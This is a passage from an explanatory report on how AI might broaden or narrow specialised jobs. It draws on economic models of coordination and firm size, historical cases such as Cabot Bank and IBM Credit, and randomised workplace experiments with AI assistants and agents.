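The best size of a firm grows quickly as its coordination score approaches 1, from about 17 members at a score of 0.9 to 174 at 0.99. Above 1, every additional member makes the others more productive, so there is no best size, and in a large enough market one AI firm supplies nearly everything. Imas and colleagues give reasons why AI might score above 1 and people can't. Copies of one model can pass on their complete working state and pursue the same objective, while people forget things, summarise badly and have their own career interests. Present-day agents still coordinate poorly, according to evidence covered later.

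If AI passes this threshold without becoming better than the best people at coding and writing, some human coordinators lose their jobs. All the specialists keep theirs, working in the niche market, which is too small for a giant firm to make full use of its size. If AI is also better at both tasks, both coordinators lose their jobs, but the specialists keep theirs because their pay can fall until they are worth hiring. Imas and colleagues apply this result only to AI just past the thresholds, and don't examine what happens if it keeps improving.

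Specialists' job security also depends on the lowest pay people will accept. In the scenarios above, anyone without a job lives on 0.25. If people can get 1 elsewhere, as much as it costs to run an AI copy, the specialists are much less secure. In one such case, AI scores 4 at both tasks and gradually improves at coordination. When its coordination reaches about 0.85, still short of the threshold, AI-only firms become cheaper than human firms and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. In another case, AI improves at the tasks inside firms that already combine people and AI, and the specialists lose their jobs gradually.

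Human coordinators don't necessarily keep their place until AI catches up with them, either. In a version of the model where firms give each task to whoever is relatively best at it, and where all the people are alike, firms employ people as long as

p + (kₕ − kₐ) × ln(1 + m) > w / r

Here p is a person's productivity relative to AI at their best task, and kₕ and kₐ are the coordination scores of people and AI. m is the best size for an AI-only firm, and w/r is the lowest pay a person will accept divided by the cost of an AI copy. In an example from Imas and colleagues, AI is twice as productive as people at everything, so p is 0.5. People have a coordination score of 0.95, and w/r is 0.6. When AI's coordination score is 0.8, the left side is 0.64, which is above 0.6, so people have jobs. When AI's score is 0.9, the left side is 0.58 and people don't have jobs, although they still coordinate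 better than AI.

Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios rather than forecasts, and the results depend closely on their assumptions. The mixed team's advantage, for instance, comes from how uneven each member's skills are. If coders scored 5 at writing instead of 1, and writers 5 at coding, each would have a competence of 6.4 alone and 7 in a mixed team. Mixing would then raise competence by only 9%, whereas it nearly triples it in the original example. An AI tool that made coders passable writers could therefore remove most of the reason to employ both, even if the tool was never as good as a specialist.

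### Managers who can oversee more people

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, treats AI as an aid to human managers. Each worker on a team takes up some of the manager's attention, c, so a manager can oversee 1/c workers at most. AI lowers c, and in Farach's illustration

c = 0.3 / (1 + K × s^β)

where K is the amount of AI, s is the manager's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and β measures how much the benefit of AI depends on that skill. The illustration is a newsroom. Without AI, a section editor can coordinate about three reporters. When K is 5, the most skilled manager can coordinate 20, so the editor-in-chief may no longer need section editors. A manager with half the skill can coordinate about 18 people if β is 0.2, but only about five if β is 3.

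Farach combines low and high values of β with two assumptions about new work. Either the number of tasks is fixed, or cheaper coordination makes new tasks worthwhile, such as a podcast or a specialist newsletter. If there is broad access to the benefits and new tasks appear, the result is a "Rising Tide", in which most people find work. If the benefits go mainly to the best managers and no new tasks appear, the result is "Winner Takes All".

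In Farach's simulation of 20 managers and 400 potential workers, β mostly affects inequality among the managers. With no new tasks, the managers' Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, reaches 0.14 when β is low and 0.38 when β is high. For both values of β, the average manager goes from earning 1.8 times as much as the average worker to 5.4 times as much, because the model gives the manager 35% of the team's output however large the team becomes. Farach acknowledges that under a different production formula the manager's share could shrink as teams grow.

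Inequality across the whole simulated economy falls, but only because about 67 of the 400 workers have jobs at the start and many more are hired later. Farach expects inequality to rise in an economy that already has full employment.

Farach agrees with Imas and colleagues that coordination is valuable when it is scarce, but AI raises managers' pay in Farach's simulation and lowers coordinators' pay in Imas and colleagues' fourteen-person example. The results differ mainly because Farach's AI only helps managers, whereas Imas and colleagues also allow competition from firms with no people in them, which sell the same product for less. Farach's case might be closer for managers in industries where licensing or customers' preferences keep such firms out.

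Farach's formula also lets the cost of coordination fall towards zero as K rises. In practice, the need to check work probably keeps that cost above zero, because an editor who oversees 20 reporters or 20 agents still has to read what they write or trust someone else who has read it.

### Which skills gain in pay

The wages in these examples are invented, but Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimate people's skills from the jobs and pay recorded in a long-running American survey. They sort about 19,000 descriptions of work tasks into 38 kinds and use a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each kind. They then calculate how pay would change if AI took over the tasks that researchers had rated in 2024 as fully automatable.

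In the model, when AI takes over a task, people spend the freed time on the other tasks in their job. Whether that raises their pay depends on what they are good at. Suppose two people earn the same in a job that is half document processing and half client work. One is better at documents and the other at client work, each by half a point on the model's skill scale. If AI takes over the documents entirely, the first person's pay falls by about 22% and the second's rises by about 28%, before any change in what the job pays everyone.

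In an earlier, 2025 version of their paper, Freund and Mann found this pattern in office and administrative jobs. People who specialised in processing information left and took pay cuts, while those who were better with customers or at coordination stayed and gained. Their later estimates point the same way across the economy, with pay rising for social skills and falling for analytical skills. Pay also rises for non-routine manual skills, such as those of the skilled trades, and low earners gain somewhat more than high earners.

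People in occupations moderately exposed to AI gain on average and those in highly exposed ones lose, but both the biggest gains and the biggest losses go to people who stay in highly exposed jobs. Many of those who lose have no better job to move to, because AI has also lowered what they could earn in the other jobs that suit them.

These estimates are better grounded than the invented examples, but they still only project what would happen if AI automated a given set of tasks. That set is probably too small by now, because the ratings date from 2024, before agents could finish a day's software work. The model also keeps occupations separate. An accountant whose bookkeeping is automated does more of an accountant's other tasks, but never takes on a lawyer's. The model is therefore more useful for predicting who gains within a function than whether the boundaries between functions will blur.

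### If an agent holds the knowledge

Freund and Mann treat each person's skills as fixed. Over a decade, though, new workers choose what to study, and they have long been choosing narrower fields. Jones (2005; final version 2009) offers an explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer, or learn a narrower field and rely on teammates for the rest. Jones drew six predictions from this, and data on individual inventors were consistent with all of them. The same mechanism could explain why doctorates have lengthened and academics collaborate more.

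Jones's argument about inventors also extends to doctors and tax lawyers, who have more to learn than their predecessors did fifty years ago. If specialties narrow because there is more to learn, an agent that already has the knowledge might widen them again. A lawyer who could get a reliable answer on any country's export rules would have less reason to spend years learning one country's.

The usual reply is that the lawyer still has to judge the answer. Ide and Talamàs leave this difficulty out of their model. They assume that a solver either supplies a correct solution or fails to solve the problem, so an AI adviser in the model never gives a wrong answer that looks right. This assumption is part of why the least knowledgeable person gains so much from advice in their results.

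How far the reply holds depends on the work. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, anyone can see whether a corrected set of accounts matches the bank statement. But someone who has never heard of an obligation under foreign law may not notice that a clause leaves it out.

It also depends on how often the agent is wrong and what a mistake costs. Suppose an agent drafts 100 contract clauses. A salesperson can check each one for $20 and catches 20% of the errors, while a lawyer charges $50 and catches 80%. Each missed error costs the company $2,000. The expected total costs are:

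| Who checks | 5 errors in 100 clauses | 1 error in 100 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | $10,000 | $3,600 |
| Lawyer | $7,000 | $5,400 |

The company should keep the lawyer while the agent makes five errors, but let the salesperson check the clauses once it makes only one. The salesperson is no better at spotting errors than before, but has fewer to miss. If a missed error cost $20,000 instead, the lawyer would be worth paying even at the lower error rate. The need for judgement is therefore a good reason to expect specialists to keep high-stakes work, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep routine work as agents become more reliable.

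If agents speed up research, people who judge new results will have more to keep up with, and their fields could narrow even as routine practice broadens. That depends on how much training people need to recognise a wrong answer, which may be far less than they need to produce a right one. Jones's data can't separate these two training requirements, because inventors at the time had to do both.

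## How earlier office technology changed specialised jobs

Economic models leave open whether AI will narrow jobs or broaden them. Earlier office computers did both. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, studied two departments in the same bank building that adopted the same technology in 1994. One reorganised its work into narrower jobs and the other into broader ones.

### Two floors of one bank

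The bank, which the researchers call Cabot Bank, was one of the twenty largest in the United States and by the late 1990s processed 2.8 million cheques a day. Its clerks had always worked with paper cheques, so only one person could have a given cheque at a time. In 1994 the bank installed software that read the amounts and cameras that photographed every cheque, so that any authorised employee could view it on a screen.

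Downstairs, the deposits department had relied on proof machine operators. An operator took a bundle of several hundred cheques from a shop, removed the staples, keyed in the amounts, compared the total with the deposit slip and tracked down any error. After imaging arrived, managers followed a standard plan from the equipment vendor and split the job:

| Task | Who did it in 1998 | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
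| Removing staples and turning cheques the same way | Cheque preparer | $9.51 |
| Reading clear amounts | Computer | – |
| Reading unclear amounts | Keyer | $10 plus a bonus for speed and accuracy |
| Finding out why a deposit doesn't balance | Image balancer | $11.00 |

The operators had earned $10.03 an hour in 1998 prices. The number of workers per million cheques fell from 67 to 53. Image balancer was a new job title, but it was hardly a new specialty, since most operators who moved into it needed only 36 hours of classes and two weeks of support.

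Upstairs, clerks dealt with exceptions, the roughly 3% of cheques that needed individual attention. One group handled overdrafts, another stopped payments at customers' request, and a third verified signatures on large cheques. If a customer who was short of cash wrote several cheques and then asked the bank to stop them, a single cheque could involve all three groups. Each clerk had to find the same piece of paper in a large box, and none of them saw the whole problem. The bank could mistakenly charge the customer for both a stopped payment and an overdraft.

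The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about the work, and the clerks suggested dividing it by customer account instead. After 80 hours of training, each clerk handled every kind of exception for a block of accounts. The overlap between an overdraft clerk's work and a stop-payment clerk's work, on the measure defined earlier, rose from about 0 to about 1.

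This reorganisation began before the imaging equipment was ready, so the researchers could see its separate effect. The new jobs alone cut the number of clerks needed for 65,000 exceptions a day from 650 to 530, and imaging then cut it to 470. Autor and colleagues therefore attribute about two thirds of the gain to reorganisation. That share probably depends on the order of the changes, because imaging alone would also have ended much of the searching for paper.

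Imaging made it easy on both floors to pass the details of a cheque from one person to another. The researchers suspect that the difficulty of doing this had been an important reason for keeping the downstairs tasks in one job. Removing staples doesn't help a clerk work out why a deposit doesn't balance, so the bank lost little by giving the two tasks to different people. Upstairs, the tasks affected each other. For example, a clerk who has just stopped a payment can anticipate a mistaken overdraft charge on the same account. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account of the study, attributes the contrast to this difference and to the upstairs managers' wish to make jobs more interesting. The technology allowed either choice, and according to a Cabot manager, some other banks introduced imaging but kept their exceptions clerks specialised.

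The merged jobs were better than the old ones, but there were fewer of them and they were harder to get. Average pay upstairs rose from $10.64 an hour in 1993 to $13.50 in 1998, although the comparison overstates the rise because the 1993 figure excludes the fifth of the staff with the most independent jobs. Managers began recruiting college graduates because they found it hard to teach people to "see the whole picture". People with only a high-school education had held almost all of the 180 positions that disappeared.

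The study covers one bank and is based on 25 interviews, about twenty hours of observation, and the bank's own productivity and pay figures, which the researchers had no independent way to check. It is good evidence that one technology can lead to either result, but it can't show how often each happens.

### One generalist with experts in reserve

A famous case of merging specialised office jobs comes from Michael Hammer and James Champy's *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993). IBM Credit lent money to customers buying IBM's products. Each request went from a clerk who logged it to a credit checker, then to someone who adapted the loan terms, a pricer who set the interest rate, and a group that wrote the quote. This took six days on average and sometimes two weeks, which gave the customer time to find another lender. Two managers walked a request from desk to desk, asked each person to deal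 with it at once, and found that the actual work took ninety minutes.

IBM Credit replaced the specialists with generalists called deal structurers, who each handled a request from start to finish. Software guided them through ordinary cases, and a small pool of experts helped with hard ones. Turnaround time fell to four hours. Hammer and Champy reported that the company also handled a hundred times as many deals with slightly fewer people. In their view, the company had been treating every request as difficult, when most needed only routine steps such as looking up a credit rating.

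Nearly all the time IBM Credit saved had been waiting time, and it might have shortened the queues without merging the jobs. The case is therefore better evidence that hand-offs are slow than that generalists do the work well. The merged job also gave one person control of both the credit check and the price. A lender that cared about separation of duties would want software to enforce limits on both, or a second person to approve large loans.

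Hammer and Champy were also selling this kind of reorganisation, and Champy was president of a consulting firm, CSC Index. Both men later issued public apologies, according to strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*. Bain & Company's *The User's Guide to Reengineering* credits Hammer with the estimate that 70% of reengineering efforts fail. If that is even roughly right, a success that he and Champy picked for their book is weak evidence of what usually happened.

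### Professionals who make their own charts

Jobs can also become broader in a way that wastes money. In 1985 Peter Sassone, an economist at Georgia Tech, began twenty case studies of office productivity in departments of five large American corporations. He measured how much work people did and what level of skill it required. Sassone published the results in 1992, and the writer Cal Newport summarises them in *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization*. Managers and professionals spent much of their time on work that lower-paid staff could have done. In one marketing department, senior professionals spent more than a day a week preparing charts for presentations. At a large commercial bank, corporate bankers spent over a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients.

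Sassone found several causes, but Newport singles out the new office computers, which let professionals do administrative tasks themselves and let companies employ fewer support staff. Sassone calculated that a typical office could save over 15% of its payroll, or about $7,400 per employee a year, by employing fewer professionals and more support staff.

An invented example shows how a saving of that size can arise. Suppose twenty professionals cost $100,000 a year each and spend a quarter of their time on clerical work, which assistants costing $40,000 a year could do just as fast. Fifteen professionals and five assistants could produce the same output for $1.7 million instead of $2 million, a saving of 15%. But if professionals have to spend 12 minutes explaining what they want for every hour an assistant works, the saving falls to 10%, and if they have to spend 36 minutes, there is no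 saving.

In Sassone's departments, the boundary between professional and clerical work had blurred, and companies got less output for the same payroll. He compared typical departments with more specialised ones and calculated what a change would save, but he didn't report the results of making the change. The five corporations he studied may also not be representative, since they were ones willing to let a researcher in.

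A more recent study, *Research: When New IT Systems Shift the Burden onto Employees* (Campion and Campion, 2021), suggests that companies might put up with such losses because the department that buys the software reduces its own workload, while the extra work is spread thinly over everyone else. In one of the study's examples, human resources staff used to explain benefits to new employees and fill in the forms, but now the employees do this themselves on a website. Campion and Campion surveyed 900 people in a US federal department with 8,000 managerial and professional staff. The average employee spent about 45 hours every two years learning to use software, most of which staff departments had imposed. That is only about 1% of working time, but it doesn't include the time people then spent on the transferred work.

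### When computers narrow jobs and when they broaden them

Economists have tried to explain these different outcomes with the trade-off between specialisation and coordination. *The Division of Labour, Worker Organisation, and Technological Change* (Borghans and ter Weel, 2004) presents a model in which computers can save time on tasks or on communication between people who do different tasks. In the model, jobs become broader when computers speed up tasks and narrower when they speed up communication.

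Suppose two specialists need 20 hours between them to produce a report and another 5 to coordinate, while a generalist needs 26 hours and has nobody to coordinate with. In these invented figures, computers then halve one kind of time or both:

| What computers halve | Two specialists | One generalist | Quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 hours | 26 hours | Specialists |
| Time on tasks | 15 hours | 13 hours | Generalist |
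| Time on communication | 22.5 hours | 26 hours | Specialists |
| Both | 12.5 hours | 13 hours | Specialists |

The generalist gains when tasks speed up because the specialists still spend 5 hours talking to each other. If task time and communication time fall by the same percentage, the better arrangement stays the same. Jobs therefore get narrower only if communication time falls by a larger percentage than task time.

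Borghans and ter Weel tested this using surveys of Dutch workplaces with more than ten employees, carried out every two years from 1990 to 1996. Workplaces that added more computers per employee tended to end up with a less varied mix of workers, which the researchers took as a sign of broader jobs. They then looked separately at 219 workplaces that had bought most of their computers in a single burst, reasoning that a network is useful for communication only once most people are on it. Those workplaces largely did not show the tendency towards broader jobs. The researchers concluded that in most workplaces in those years, computers mainly helped people do tasks faster, so jobs broadened.

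Both measures are indirect. The survey recorded employees' level of education but not their tasks, so an insurer that replaced a mix of clerks and graduates with graduates alone would count as having broader jobs, even if each graduate did one narrow task all day. A company might also buy all its computers at once because the supplier offered a discount.

Lindbeck and Snower (1999), in *Multi-Task Learning and the Reorganization of Work*, concluded instead that better communication can make jobs less specialised. They argued that people learn from one task how to do another better, as when someone in sales finds out what customers want and uses it to improve the product. In their model, a firm chooses how to split a worker's time between two tasks. The worker should do only one if practice matters most, but both if they learn enough from each task to help with the other. Computers strengthen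 this second effect by giving people easier access to information from other parts of the firm, and the best arrangement can then change abruptly from full specialisation to a mixed job.

Easier access to information therefore narrows jobs in Borghans and ter Weel's model and broadens them in Lindbeck and Snower's. Both happened at Cabot Bank. Jobs narrowed downstairs, where workers learned little from one task that helped with another, and broadened upstairs, where they learned a lot. Lindbeck and Snower also expected better education and workers' dislike of monotonous jobs to break down barriers between occupations. But they acknowledged in a footnote that much work in research, medicine and law was becoming more specialised. Their argument may apply better to a company's functions than to specialties within a profession, where each field takes years to learn.

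Computers also changed who made decisions. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) used the idea behind the knowledge hierarchy to study American and European manufacturers. Software that gave plant managers and production workers better information was associated with more autonomy for them and more people reporting to each manager. Data networks were associated with less autonomy, presumably because it was easier to ask someone higher up. The results were similar when the study used differences in telephone and data costs caused by national regulation, which makes it less likely that some other feature of the firms explains the pattern. However, more autonomy does not necessarily mean a broader job, since a machinist can make every decision about one operation and never do anything else.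 Factories may also be a poor guide to legal or finance departments.

### What is different about agents

The software in these cases needed rules written in advance. Autor and colleagues describe it as a series of "if-then-do" commands that typically couldn't continue in situations the programmer hadn't foreseen. This limit determined which work was left for people. At Cabot Bank, computers read the legible amounts, while people handled bad handwriting, deposits that didn't balance and disputed charges.

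An agent can try to work out why a deposit doesn't balance, or look through a customer's account and recommend whether to pay a cheque, without needing a rule for every case. So exceptions may not stay with people, as they did upstairs at the bank. At a lender like IBM Credit, the deal structurers who handled ordinary requests with software would now be more exposed to automation than the experts who helped them with difficult ones.

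The old software's rejections were also useful, because they showed which cases needed a person. In 1999 Cabot's software read about 57% of the amounts, and the rest went to keyers. It also misread some amounts, and those mistakes were particularly expensive to correct later, so the bank adjusted the software to minimise the total cost of processing. An agent can give a plausible but wrong answer instead of rejecting a case, so the case never reaches the experts. A company would have to check a sample of finished work to find out which kinds of case it should send to a person.

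The trade-off between faster tasks and easier communication still applies, but agents can affect both sides at once. It also matters, as it did at Cabot, whether people learn something about one task by doing another.

Cabot's exceptions department achieved most of its improvement before the new equipment was running, by merging jobs that it could have merged years earlier. Managers said that in the late 1980s the bank had been too busy absorbing other banks to consider merging the jobs. If a company introduces agents and merges jobs at the same time, its figures won't show how much of the gain it could have had without the agents.

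## Randomised experiments on doing another specialist's work with AI

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of AI from the effect of reorganising jobs, because chance decides who gets the AI and everyone's job stays the same. Two such experiments, at Procter & Gamble and IG Group, tested AI on work that normally needs someone from another function. In both, when people were producing ideas and plans, AI made up for much of the knowledge they lacked. At IG, it helped much less when people had to finish a piece of work in a field far from their own.

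### One person with AI or two people without it

New products at Procter & Gamble usually start with a small team of research and commercial staff. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested whether AI could stand in for a member of such a team. Between May and July 2024, 791 of the company's professionals took part in a one-day online workshop on real problems from their own business units. They worked either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one research employee, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Expert judges who didn't know which participants had used AI scored each proposal from 1 to 10.

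| Who wrote the proposal | Average score, compared with one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 6.3% higher | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 9.6% higher | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 10.2% higher | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI moderately improved the scores of people working alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person working alone with AI would beat about 64% of those working alone without it. Pairs gained only about 4 percentage points from AI, which could be due to chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take the smaller gain for pairs as a rough sign that 60% of AI's benefit to a lone worker comes from doing what a human partner would otherwise do.

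The judges also rated how technical each proposal was. Among people who worked alone without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-focused ones. With AI, that difference disappeared. Proposals from pairs without AI fell into a technical cluster and a commercial one, probably because one partner dominated each pair, whereas proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly.

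This is good evidence that AI can make the output of two functions more alike, but it shows less about what the people in them can do themselves. In many proposals, more than three quarters of the sentences came from the AI almost word for word. A chemist and a brand manager who both submit mostly what GPT-4 wrote will appear equally technical, even if neither has learned anything about the other's field. The proposals were also early ideas, so nobody had to make the product or sell it.

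Among employees working alone, AI raised the scores of those who rarely work on new products by about three quarters as much as it did for those who develop products regularly. Working with a colleague but without AI barely improved the less experienced group's scores. These figures are approximate because the subgroups are small.

Human partners seem to have been more useful than AI for choosing between ideas. Everyone wrote five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for those with AI, whether they worked alone or in pairs. (A random pick would be right 20% of the time.) Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that a chatbot tends to agree where a colleague would object, and that people may judge ideas less critically when they didn't fully develop them. Participants may also not have asked the AI to help them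 choose. Those with AI still developed better ideas on average, because their initial five were better.

Only pairs with AI were clearly more likely than a lone person without AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth. This is a weaker argument for pairs than it seems, because two people working separately with AI produce two proposals. At the rates in the table, the chance that at least one reaches the top tenth is 1 − 0.923², or about 15%, the same as for a pair with AI. That calculation treats the two proposals as independent, which may be wrong if both people use the same model. Someone would also have to recognise the better proposal, and people with AI were not especially good at that.

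### Planning and writing an article

Participants in the Procter & Gamble workshop produced only proposals. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested planning and finished work separately at IG Group, a British derivatives trading company. IG's web analysts write articles about investing for the company's website. Seventy-eight employees each planned and then wrote such an article in 2024, some with the company's own AI tool and some without. They included web analysts; marketing specialists, who knew roughly what the analysts did but didn't write articles; and technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists.

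IG executives graded the work from 1 to 5. The results below come from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) and Rand's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (2026).

| | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 12 | 26 | 40 |
| Planning without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
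| Planning with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Writing with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | About 3.4 |

With AI, all three groups planned equally well, and the marketing specialists wrote almost as well as the analysts. But the technologists scored about 3.4 for writing with or without AI.

The researchers explain this by knowledge distance, meaning how far a task is from what a worker was trained to do. Rand compares it to learning an instrument. Someone who plays one woodwind can pick up another fairly easily, but would find a string instrument much harder. An outline follows a template, so even an outsider can tell whether it is reasonable. Writing the article takes many small judgements about tone and audience, and marketing specialists had enough background to make them.

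According to *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), the technologists made the mistake of editing the article like technical documentation. They cut it below the best length for search engines, removed marketing language and deleted the lines that invite readers to take the next step. One data scientist admitted to having "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'".

According to Harvard Business Review, however, many technologists pasted in what the AI wrote. Bojinov, a co-author of the study, told Charter, a publication about work, that people in an unfamiliar field perform "at the baseline of the model". If outsiders mostly copy, their work will improve with each new model, without any training. If they instead spoil good drafts, a better model will help only if they leave its text alone. In that case, a company might do better to have AI write the article and an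 analyst check it, without a technologist. Grading the tool's unedited drafts alongside the employees' articles would help show which account is more accurate.

The time saved also matters in judging the technologists' score. Across all participants, AI cut the average time for planning from 63 minutes to 23, and for writing from 87 minutes to 22. A company with no analyst available might accept an article graded 3.4 if it took 45 minutes instead of two and a half hours. It would be less willing to accept a contract of the same quality, because one missed clause can cost far more than the saved time is worth.

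Charter notes that the sample was very small. If about half of the twelve analysts had AI, the finding that marketing specialists matched them rests on a comparison with about six people. The experiment covered only three occupations and one kind of article, so it can't show how far a person's expertise can be from the task before AI no longer closes the gap. The technologists may differ from the other groups in taste as well as knowledge, since some preferred plain articles and the graders were looking for good marketing.

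Other research suggests that working far from one's own field isn't always a disadvantage. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), a small study without random assignment, researchers found AI most helpful in the field they knew less well. One learned little new about operations management, her main field, but a good deal about labour economics. This is compatible with the IG results, because finding out which ideas exist in a field is more like planning an article than writing one. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), an experiment with university students, the gains depended on skill in using AI rather than on prior knowledge.

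Someone who can do a task with AI has not necessarily learned to do it alone. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated adults on a business task, but not on follow-up work without AI. A marketing specialist who uses AI to write like an analyst might likewise need an analyst when the tool fails.

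If the IG results hold elsewhere, specialties within a function should blur sooner than the functions themselves. Bojinov told Charter that people may no longer need to make a career of search engine optimisation and would do better as broader marketers, though he still expects marketing knowledge to be essential. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit to move as AI improves, so the IG scores are better evidence of which boundaries will weaken first than of which will last ten years.

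### Whether people still ask the specialists

An experiment reported by the business school INSEAD found that using AI increased knowledge sharing and collaboration between colleagues, even though a salesperson who can learn from AI what a technician knows might stop asking the technician. Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some received an AI assistant that could draw on the firm's own knowledge, and the others worked as usual.

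After three months, employees with the assistant worked with more colleagues and exchanged knowledge more often than those without. Specialists gained more than generalists as sources of knowledge for others, while generalists had the larger increase in the number of projects they carried out. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, the specialists were technical support staff and the generalists were sales staff. The sales staff were therefore generalists because they combined other people's expertise, not necessarily because they did the work of several functions themselves.

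The researchers suggest that contact became closer because AI frees time that people can spend with colleagues and makes each person more useful to ask. If they are right, sales and technical support could remain separate functions while depending on each other more. Answering colleagues takes time, which might be one reason the specialists' own output rose less.

These measures don't show whether any tasks moved from one role to another. Sales staff may have completed more projects because they did the same sales work faster. Or they may have answered simple technical questions themselves and taken only the hard ones to support, as the knowledge-hierarchy model would predict. Specialists would then handle fewer routine problems, even though more people consulted them.

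Some of the extra contact may also have been temporary. The assistant gave only some staff access to company knowledge, so colleagues without the assistant had a reason to ask those who had it. That reason would disappear once everyone had the assistant. The earlier version of the paper describes random assignment of whole teams, in which case the effective sample size would be closer to 42 than to 316.

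### An agent as a partner

The AI in these experiments answered questions or drafted text when asked. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested an agent that could act on its own in a shared workspace. In October 2024, they randomly paired 2,234 people in the United States either with another person or with an agent built on GPT-4o, without telling them which. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, edit the wording, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an ad.

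People with an agent submitted 50% more ads each than people with a human partner, but fewer than a human pair submitted together. If each person in a pair made 100 ads, the pair would make 200, compared with 150 for a person with an agent, so the agent did not fully replace a second person. Ju and Aral had no group of people working alone, so it isn't clear how much the agent contributed. Someone working alone might have made nearly as many ads as someone with an agent, because they wouldn't have had to stop and consult a partner.

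A separate group of people rated the ads on a seven-point scale, scoring the wording of those made with an agent 0.32 points higher and the images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then showed about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they received 4.9 million views. Ads from the two kinds of team had about the same click rate and cost per click.

The agent also changed what people did during the 40 minutes. People working with it sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. More of their messages were about the task and fewer were social. They left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs, and so spent more of their effort directing the work. People who left more of the writing to the agent tended to get better wording, but their ads also resembled one another more. These are only correlations,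 because Ju and Aral didn't control how much each person delegated.

If an agent is good at wording and weak at images, a company might use it for the wording and keep its designer. The weakness at images may already be out of date, though. Like the experiments at Procter & Gamble and IG, this one ran in 2024, and its agent made images with DALL-E 3, an early image generator. The habit of directing an agent may last longer than the agent's 2024 strengths and weaknesses.

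Ju and Aral also recruited members of the public rather than professional copywriters and designers, so their results can't show whether a copywriter with an agent could replace a designer. Testing this would require an experiment like the one at IG, with professionals from both occupations and an agent that can carry out the work.

### Six months of AI in ordinary jobs

Doing an unfamiliar task in an experiment is different from taking it over at work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half were randomly assigned to receive Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Firms were meant to keep to this assignment for six months, but some workers in the comparison group obtained Copilot anyway.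 Microsoft's software recorded how the workers spent their time.

Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 hours less a week on email, which had taken them nearly 12 hours a week before the experiment. The reduction was about 3.6 hours for those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Time in meetings did not change significantly, although people used Copilot most in meetings. Workers also did not become the main author of more documents, which Dillon and colleagues interpret as a sign that the workers had not taken on new responsibilities.

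Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed the parts of their work that they could change alone. A worker can handle email differently without asking anyone, but has to agree with colleagues on shorter meetings or a new split of the writing. Each firm could buy at most 300 Copilot licences, so the median worker had only one close colleague with access. The half of the sample with more such colleagues showed no clearly different pattern, but even in that half, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what happens when a whole department adopts AI.

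How much people used the tool also depended heavily on their firm. Workers with access used Copilot in about 6% of weeks on average at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted use better than their industry or previous work habits did. Training and management may explain part of this, but Dillon and colleagues had no data on either.

The records also don't show whether the kind of work changed, because Dillon and colleagues could see how long someone spent in a document but not what it contained. A marketing employee who started drafting contracts instead of brochures would have looked the same in the data. To calculate the overlap between two functions, researchers would need to know what people were working on as well as which program they had open.

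Workers given Copilot kept otherwise unchanged jobs, and the experiments at Procter & Gamble and IG also left pay, authority and regular duties as they were. For example, a Procter & Gamble researcher who wrote a strong commercial proposal did not gain control of a marketing budget. Harvard Business Review points out that marketing, sales and product teams differ in their budgets and power structures as well as their expertise. Firms that also changed budgets and power structures might see specialist roles blur more than the experiments suggest, or less if departments resisted. A task lasting an hour or a day is also unlikely to include the rare, difficult cases that firms often employ specialists to handle.

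*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese technology company Alibaba that came closer to changing the job itself. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 customer service workers supervised an AI agent on the chats it could handle and answered the rest themselves. Another 345 workers answered all their chats without the agent. For chats the agent could handle, Alibaba paid workers by volume, whether the agent or a person did the work. Otherwise, workers would have had a reason to keep chats away from the agent.

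In its experiment, Alibaba divided one occupation's work between people and an agent, and didn't ask anyone to do another specialist's job. The company gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, so if they later took on tasks from other departments, no group without the agent remained to compare them with.

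## What records of work and hiring show so far

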